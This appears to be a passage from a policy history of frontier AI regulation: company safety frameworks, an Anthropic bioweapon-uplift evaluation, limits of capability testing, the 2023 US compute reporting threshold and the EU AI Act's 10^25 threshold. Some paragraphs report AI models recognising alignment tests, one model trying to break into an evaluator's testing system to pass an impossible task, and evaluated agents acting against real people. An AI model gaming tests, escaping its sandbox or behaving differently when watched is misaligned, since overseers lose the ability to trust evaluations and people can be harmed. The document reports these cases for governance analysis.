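At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks by February 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recounts that each company had to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or release a model at all. The wording let them define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Governments now expected the whole industry to do what one company had begun as an experiment in September 2023, but there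 was no penalty for a company that ignored this expectation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a framework of this kind works in practice. The threat was a person or small group with basic scientific training who wanted to make a biological weapon but lacked the knowledge. A model crossed Anthropic's capability threshold for level 3 if it could significantly help such people create or obtain a weapon and use it. Choosing this threat was a judgement, and a framework built around surveillance or mass fraud would have led to different tests.

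No company can measure the threat directly, so Anthropic needed a safe task that resembled it closely enough to be informative. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders marked the plans against a list of necessary steps. Someone had to decide which steps mattered and how to score a plan that got most of them right but one badly wrong. A written plan also doesn't test the laboratory skill a real attempt would require.

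According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the group with only the internet scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of about 13 percentage points:

63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

The model therefore multiplied the average score by about two and a half. The groups were small, and the margins of error allow a wide range of multiples. If the true scores were 50% and 38%, the multiple would be 1.3, and if they were 76% and 12%, it would be 6.3. One experiment could not show whether the word "significantly" applied to the model's effect.

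Anthropic weighed this result with several other tests and announced that it had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. Automated filters would block answers that could help with such weapons, and tighter security would make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had chosen its own rule for handling uncertainty, and a company that required proof of danger before acting could have released the model with no new safeguards after seeing the same results.

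Koessler and colleagues wanted to put capability thresholds on a firmer basis by starting from an acceptable level of risk, as other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a regulator would set an acceptable risk, work out how a model could add to it, and place the capability threshold where the added risk becomes too large.

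To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose 20 groups a year try to acquire a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 0.2%. If a model multiplies each group's chance by 2.5, that rises to about 0.5%, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. A government willing to accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points would then require safeguards that remove at least two thirds of the added risk.

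Nobody knows how many groups there really are or how likely they are to succeed, and a plan that scores 2.5 times higher is not necessarily 2.5 times likelier to work. AI developers have expert guesses rather than the records of millions of flights that aviation regulators have. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended basing decisions mainly on capabilities, which are easier to test, and using risk estimates to help choose the capability thresholds.

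### What a failed attempt proves

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a model may fail only because the testers asked in the wrong way. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers found that it solved many more problems when they prompted it to reason step by step. Any test run before then would have underestimated the model's abilities.

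Chance adds to the difficulty. A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time will fail every attempt in about one in 20 tests of 100 attempts each (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and its testers might then conclude that it cannot do the task. A criminal who can also make 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They can train the model further on the task, give it better tools, and include easier versions of the task to notice progress before the model manages the hardest one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months after release, because users keep finding new ways to improve a model's performance. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once they have published its files for anyone to download.

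Models have also become better at recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it, though it does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. AISI had already drawn this conclusion about two earlier Anthropic models. Neither tried on its own initiative to sabotage safety research, but AISI said it could not rule out that they acted differently because they recognised the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

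It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company had reported how often its newest model recognised tests but had given little or no estimate of the effect on its behaviour. The request is reasonable, because a regulator who knows only how often a model recognises tests cannot tell how far to discount the results.

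A high score can mislead too, if the model earned it by cheating. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that was impossible because of a set-up mistake. The model tried to break into the institute's testing system, running code on an outside service until it triggered a security alert. Testers who look only at the final score may mistake cheating for the skill they meant to measure, although this attempt did reveal something useful about the model.

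Tests for dangerous abilities can do harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could end with the model spreading. Nothing so serious has happened at AISI, but in August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened control of internet access, had begun to monitor tests as they ran, and could resume most of its work. A law that requires dangerous tests also needs to include rules for running them securely.

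### Whether safety belongs to the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that nobody can determine whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email can ask for a marketing message and add the malicious link afterwards. The request looks ordinary, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences to be outside the model, such as in email filters and secure web browsers, which have to stop fraudulent messages whoever writes them.

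Supporters of evaluations had conceded part of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that risk often depends on context and that an ability should count as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Anthropic's experiment follows this principle by including an internet-only group for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted testing to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They thought independent parties should lead it because developers have an interest in the results.

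People still disagree about how often defences outside the model will be good enough. Email filters block fraud every day, and a few missed messages do limited damage, but a single failure to stop a pathogen could be catastrophic. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, as Anderljung and colleagues also recommended, but a regulator who doubts that every supplier will do so has good reason to test the model as well. The case for regulating uses, as IBM's Montgomery proposed to the Senate, is much stronger for fraud and disinformation.

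### Who decides how much danger is too much

The companies that made commitments in Seoul wrote their own thresholds, chose most of their own tests and judged whether they had passed. Developers have some claim to this role because they know their models best and, in 2023, hardly anyone else had the expertise. But a company that finds its model too dangerous loses money by saying so. Koessler and colleagues called regulators "the most legitimate actors" to decide what risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. Governments have since taken on only part of this role. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the largest models are expected to run evaluations but still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The US government turned to classified benchmarks in 2026.

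Self-imposed rules are also easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had been the strictest part of its 2023 policy. The underlying problem, as Musk had told the governors in 2017, is that a company that stops alone may fall behind one that does not. Six months after Anthropic dropped the commitments, its *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, and early standards would be bad ones to freeze in law. Still, when a company writes the rule it has to obey, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed the rule to correct a mistake or to suit itself.

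Outside review is a partial remedy, and it has expanded quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models would act against its intentions, along with a review by METR. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk very low but not negligible, and described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later adopt. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

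In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. In October, three METR researchers examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

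That review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues said that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR received extensive private data for a second review, in November, and again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

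Wider access brought a new limit on what the public could see. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors develop AI faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see the redacted evidence, but other readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

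## The 2023 US executive order and its reporting line at 10^26 operations

Until late 2023, the US government knew little more about the largest AI models than their developers chose to tell it. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The 36-page order also covers discrimination, jobs and privacy. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, regard the order as the first working example of a compute threshold.

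### From a definition to three numbers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models". It defines these as models that learn from broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. To meet the definition, a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

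The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically across many targets; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The last example put loss of control, the subject of many of the early warnings, in a presidential order alongside weapons and hacking. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still met the definition if it had the underlying ability.

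A developer could not apply this definition before training. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three interim lines applied:

| What the line covered | Interim line | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | $104 million of computing |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | $104,000 of computing |
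| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second | 50,000 H100 chips |

The equivalents use Clark's assumptions about the H100 chip, and the two prices include his allowance for bugs and breakdowns. For models, the interim thresholds replaced the whole definition with a single count of operations, so a developer did not have to work out how broad its data was or whether its model could help a terrorist. The count included integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching to a different number format.

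The order did not explain why it set a much lower reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A likely reason is that a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field after far less training than a general one. Training GPT-3, a general model, took three times as much computation as this lower line.

The cluster threshold applied to computing speed, while the other two applied to total operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, or 29 days at the 40% efficiency that Clark assumed. A company with 10,000 H100 chips could perform the same number in about 21 weeks without owning a reportable cluster, but it would still have to report the model.

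Some readers misread these thresholds. David Vorick, quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, thought the 10^23 threshold applied to integer operations instead of biology. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, described 10^26 as calculations per second. On Clark's figures, that speed would require about 50 billion H100 chips.

### What a company had to report

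A company developing a model above the line, or showing an intention to do so, had to give the federal government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". It had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model) and how it protected them. It also had to share its red-teaming results and describe what it had done to make the model safer. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

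The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which ARC Evals had investigated in GPT-4. This interim list did not mention deceiving human overseers, although the definition did.

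The reporting provisions did not expressly require companies to run tests. Before the guidance existed, a developer that had done no red-teaming would have had no results to report. The provisions also did not require companies to report accidents, so the order used compute thresholds and model evaluations but not incident reporting.

A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The chip controls of 2022 had not covered such rentals. Under the interim test, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. This provision relied on emergency economic powers, which Congress had granted in a different law.

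### A defence law used to ask questions

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the military. Commerce set out its legal argument in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The act lets the President obtain information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Earlier orders had passed it to Commerce and then to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

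To use the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to connect AI models to defence. It said that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know who was developing such models, whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce justified asking for tests of dangerous abilities by arguing that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

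The first steps of this argument concern ordinary industrial planning. The last is closer to public safety, although it still concerns national defence. None of the powers Commerce cited would have let it set a safety standard, order a company to fix a model or forbid a release. A company could report that its model had failed every test, release it anyway and still comply in full.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, acknowledged much of this on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that June. He said the order "doesn't limit what [companies] can develop" but compelled them to give the government much more detailed test information than they published. The government had no authority to make them show the public their training data or to require more secure systems. "At some point we are going to need Congress," he said. He also said the order made sure companies were "actually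 doing the safety tests", but its text does not go that far.

He expected the guidance on testing to give the reports more influence. Commerce would base its questions on the guidance, and companies that knew the questions in advance might change their procedures to have good answers. A reporting duty could plausibly improve conduct this way, but only if companies care what the government thinks of their answers.

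### Where 10^26 came from

Several groups had backed some kind of compute threshold before October 2023. Pistillo and colleagues count OpenAI among them, which suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute in May 2023. Microsoft wrote the same month that compute might be "the best option on offer today". The figure 10^26 appeared in at least two public proposals that year.

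In July, Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 operations only as an example of a threshold, saying they had no definite recommendation. Besides the practical advantages of measuring compute, they noted that anyone who can afford that much can probably afford to comply. They also believed that no broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities. A blanket exemption below 10^26 would therefore remove uncertainty for small and academic developers without much reducing safety. To keep up with better algorithms, they suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as some sums set in law rise with inflation. The order left updates to the Secretary's judgement.

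On 19 September, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott proposed the same figure to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott, who had previously worked on technology policy at the White House, was at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott's plan was much stricter than the order. Companies above this threshold would have to keep their models secure, rather than only describe their security, and undergo independent assessments before, during and after training. The government could hold back a model that was not safe enough, in a process similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

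RAND also helped with the order itself, though accounts differ on how much. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz of Texas cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. He overstated RAND's influence when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, since its reporting provisions included neither the independent assessment nor the power to hold a model back.

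Cruz suspected that the order served established AI companies. He noted that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, and that RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the industry. Buchanan later faced similar claims about the funding of his former employer, a Georgetown University research centre. In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he said that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Neither Cruz's letter nor Buchanan's reply mentions the choice of 10^26. The threshold is weak evidence for Cruz's suspicion, because it put the new duty on the richest developers and exempted their smaller competitors.

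The documents therefore show that RAND contributed to the order and that one of its experts had publicly proposed the number, but not who wrote it into the order or why. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that people who crafted such rules saw the threshold as an imperfect way to separate existing models from the next, possibly more powerful generation. This fits Alstott's description and the reasoning of Anderljung and colleagues. It is reasonable to infer that the White House wanted to learn about new models without revisiting those already on sale.

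Ten days before the order, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used for models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so this threshold would have been about a fifth of Biden's. It would have given the government information about models that millions of people were already using. The higher threshold was simpler but delayed reporting. If the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, they would take about 14 months to grow fivefold.

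### The quarterly rule that never took effect

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a fixed schedule for the reports that the order required on an "ongoing basis". A company would have to email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, stating whether it had begun, or planned to begin within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. After reporting an activity, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop emailing the bureau.

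The proposal kept the general reporting line at 10^26 operations but changed the definition of a cluster. Machines no longer had to be in one data centre, and the networking speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A separate survey would cover biological models. The order had counted the compute used to train a model, whereas the proposal counted the compute in a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns. A developer who used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for later training might have argued that neither run crossed the line, although the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 did.

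The bureau's proposal also added a fourth category to the three kinds of information about models listed in the order. It covered "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models or to national security risks. The bureau said its questions might go beyond these topics. The answers would be confidential.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. This added very little to the cost of a reportable training run. Clark had expected a heavier burden, writing in March 2024 that companies above the threshold would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

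### Objections to the line and replies

Cruz said the order let officials monitor every company that was even considering an AI model, but the reporting duty applied only above set thresholds. His description of the order as an attempt to restrict AI "through regulatory fiat" has more force, because Congress had not voted on the reporting duty and Commerce had to justify questions about AI safety under a law written for military supply. That law also limited the government to asking questions, which weakens Cruz's further charge that the order was a plan to control what Americans could see and share.

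The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, argued in a July 2024 paper quoted by KSL that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk, and that those in force were likely to fail. Omaar (2024) criticised compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought the measure had been chosen in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. He also pointed out that a widely used product could do much more harm to society than a larger experimental model.

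Hooker was right that no experiment had linked 10^26 operations to a particular danger, and Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that there was no rigorous way to predict which models would be dangerous. These points would be decisive against a ban on models above the line, but they matter less for a questionnaire, because including a harmless model only means a few weeks of paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error, and outside biology the order had no general way to catch one.

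Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but called it "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of 10^26 operations. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to report the model and could then have continued working on it.

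The complaint that reporting would burden open research is weak for general models, because few university laboratories could spend $100 million on one training run. It is stronger for biology, where a run of 10^23 operations costs about as much as a researcher's annual salary. The proposed rule's definition of a company could include universities and research centres, so a small team publishing a biological model might have faced the same kinds of questions about security and testing as OpenAI. Postponing the biological survey left this problem unsolved.

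### What the government learned before the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The bureau confirmed in its September proposal that it had received answers. The answers were confidential, so the public does not know how many companies replied, what tests they described or whether any official acted on the results.

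The regular reports never began. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In April 2024, RAND researchers had warned in a paper that Cruz quoted that a new president could overturn the order, and had recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

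No publicly known model crossed the general line while the order was in force. The September proposal stated that the line exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, posted in February 2025, identified no model above it. Companies may have been training larger models they had not announced, which the duty to report plans was meant to reveal to the government. The order lasted less than 15 months, about as long as the largest training runs would have needed to grow from GPT-4's level of compute to 10^26 operations.

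California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which a state senator had put into a bill in February 2024. The federal government returned to measuring what models can do with Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which uses classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

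## The EU AI Act and its presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and the proposal had no category for a model like the one behind it. The Commission had modeled the proposal on product safety law, with rules that depended on what people used an AI system for. The proposal would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and left most others alone. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, reports that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications. A company that supplied a model to other businesses would only have had to cooperate with them.

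These rules suited a program built to sort job applications, because its maker knows what it will be used for. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses, and Senator Hirono raised the same objection to IBM's plan. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, called a fixed list of uses "too static for AI made in 2023".

### From uses to models

The Council, which represents the national governments, changed its position several times. Slovenia, which chaired it in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, the next chair, added a section on it. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later. Kutterer notes that a provider could escape the requirements by forbidding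 high-risk uses in its terms. Microsoft (2023) complained that the Council's approach would burden many low-risk systems, and preferred the European Parliament's rules, which were written for foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose models).

Parliament adopted those rules on 14 June 2023. Developers would have to test their models for risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. They would also have to register each model in an EU database before release, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The rules would apply to every foundation model, so a small company would have the same basic duties for its model as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

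The three institutions then had to agree on one text. In early October 2023 the Commission suggested two tiers, with good practices for all foundation models and further duties, such as outside audits, for some of them (Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023)). That required a way to tell the tiers apart. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of the year, set out the options in a 17 October note to the other governments (the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023)).

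The Spanish note proposed a special tier for models with capabilities beyond the state of the art. It conceded that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure such capabilities, and so fell back on training compute as a proxy. The threshold would match the best models that people expected in 2024 and 2025. Spain also considered several other tests, and most of them survived in some form:

| Test | Note of 17 October | Draft of 28 November | Final Act |
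|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Level expected of the best models of 2024–25 | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Business users in the EU | 10,000, for a separate tier of widely used systems | 10,000, as a second way into the top tier | 10,000, as one criterion when the Commission designates a model |
| Individual users | 45 million, for the same separate tier | Not used | A criterion, with no number |
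| Capability benchmarks | To replace or adjust the compute threshold later | A criterion | A criterion |
| Amount of training data | A possible extra test | A criterion | A criterion |
| High-risk applications built on the model | A possible extra test | Not used | Not used |

User numbers reflect a risk that compute does not, since a mediocre model with 45 million users can do a great deal of damage. But a developer learns them only after release, so they can't be used to decide which models to test beforehand. Benchmarks come closest to measuring danger, but in 2023 there was no agreed set to write into law.

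### The fight over the top tier

Agreement seemed close after a negotiating session on 24 October, when Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for all foundation models (Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*). France, Germany and Italy then refused binding rules for the models themselves, and the talks stalled on 10 November (Bareis, 2023). The three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, in an informal paper seen by Euractiv (2023). Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, wrote that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of complying. The main industry associations of Germany and France also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two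 tiers (Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023).

Google made the most detailed case against the compute threshold in a lobbying paper that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later put online. The paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), compares two hypothetical models trained with the same number of operations. One developer cleans its data, tests the model continuously and keeps checking it after release, while the other does none of this, yet the threshold treats both models alike. Google also pointed out that small models such as Mistral 7B were performing surprisingly well, so a dangerous model might fall below any threshold. It preferred to classify models by their test results, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the factory built them.

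Google was right about compute, and the Spanish note contained much the same admission, but Google's alternative of performance tests was weaker. Google conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined" and wanted voluntary codes to define them, so the law would have covered nobody until the industry agreed on tests. It also wanted the tests to give credit for a model's safety features, while acknowledging that some forms of release allow people to remove them. A regulator who classified a downloadable model by its behaviour with those features on could badly underestimate what it could do without them.

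Supporters of binding rules argued that self-regulation would push the burden onto thousands of smaller businesses that build products on other companies' models. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, wrote that it is better to fix an error once in the model than in every product. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) cites an estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, that compliance would cost about 1% of the development costs of a model trained with 10^24 operations. Hacker thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford that.

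The 1% figure depends on what counts as development. Under Clark's assumptions, the computing for such a model costs about $1 million, and 1% of that would pay a lawyer for a few weeks. The estimate is plausible only if salaries, data and failed experiments cost far more than the final training run, as they probably did at the leading companies. The share would be higher for a small newcomer. A threshold ten times higher largely resolved this concern in 2023, because few newcomers could reach it.

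### How 10^26 became 10^25

Spain's second note, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023), dated 28 November, contained a full draft. It presumed that a model belonged in the top tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order a month earlier. Kutterer describes a threshold of 10^25, based on a version that Spain distributed on 7 December. The negotiators reached their deal on 8 December.

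Neither the two Council notes nor Kutterer's history explains why the threshold fell tenfold in nine days. Kutterer reports that the negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. On Clark's assumptions, that much computing would cost from about $1,000 to about $104 million. Kutterer traces the idea of an exact threshold partly to the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had offered 10^26 as an example, but finds it unclear how the EU's lower figure relates to theirs.

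The draft's definition of "high-impact capabilities" may explain the change from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. It covered capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In late 2023 those models included GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have excluded models that met the definition. Hacker thought that GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded the new threshold. He still considered it too high and wanted 10^24, which would have added models such as GPT-3.5 and the first Claude.

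Some of the duties shrank as the threshold came down. The October note had called for regular testing by outsiders approved by a new AI Office, and for checks by independent auditors. The November draft omitted both but required the developer of every general-purpose model to evaluate it. The December deal kept the evaluation duty only for the top tier. Some governments were still dissatisfied, and the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* pointed out that four member states could be enough to block a law in the Council. No such group formed, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

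### How a model enters the tier

The Act calls the top tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market, or public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. In banking, the term refers to a failure that spreads from one institution to others. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act applies the term too broadly, to almost any large social harm.

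Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The count is cumulative and, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A model that used 8 × 10^24 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^24 for these other steps would therefore cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The American proposal of 2024 counted single training runs, so it might not have covered such a model.

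Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption at the same time by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

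The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. Biden's order had no similar general provision for adding models below its threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

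All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

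Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, shows how these steps fit together. It would have crossed the threshold about a quarter of the way through its training, but Meta could have calculated the total in advance, so the two weeks for notification would have started before training did. Meta might try to rebut the presumption by showing that newer models had left Llama far behind, since the definition refers to the most advanced ones. If that failed, all four extra duties would apply. As Hacker notes, free publication of a model does not exempt it from them. (Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Act as adopted gave models of that age until August 2027 to comply.)

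Carey and Kutterer both criticise the definition of high-impact capabilities as circular. A model counts as risky if it is as capable as the most capable models, but the definition doesn't specify which abilities are dangerous. This matters most to developers of models below 10^25, who cannot easily predict whether the Commission will designate them. Above 10^25, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can rebut the presumption. Carey counted about 25 models above the threshold in 2025, compared with the handful Hacker had in mind in December 2023. Cheaper training has also made it harder to tell whether the threshold still captures the right models.

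### The Code of Practice and its four risks

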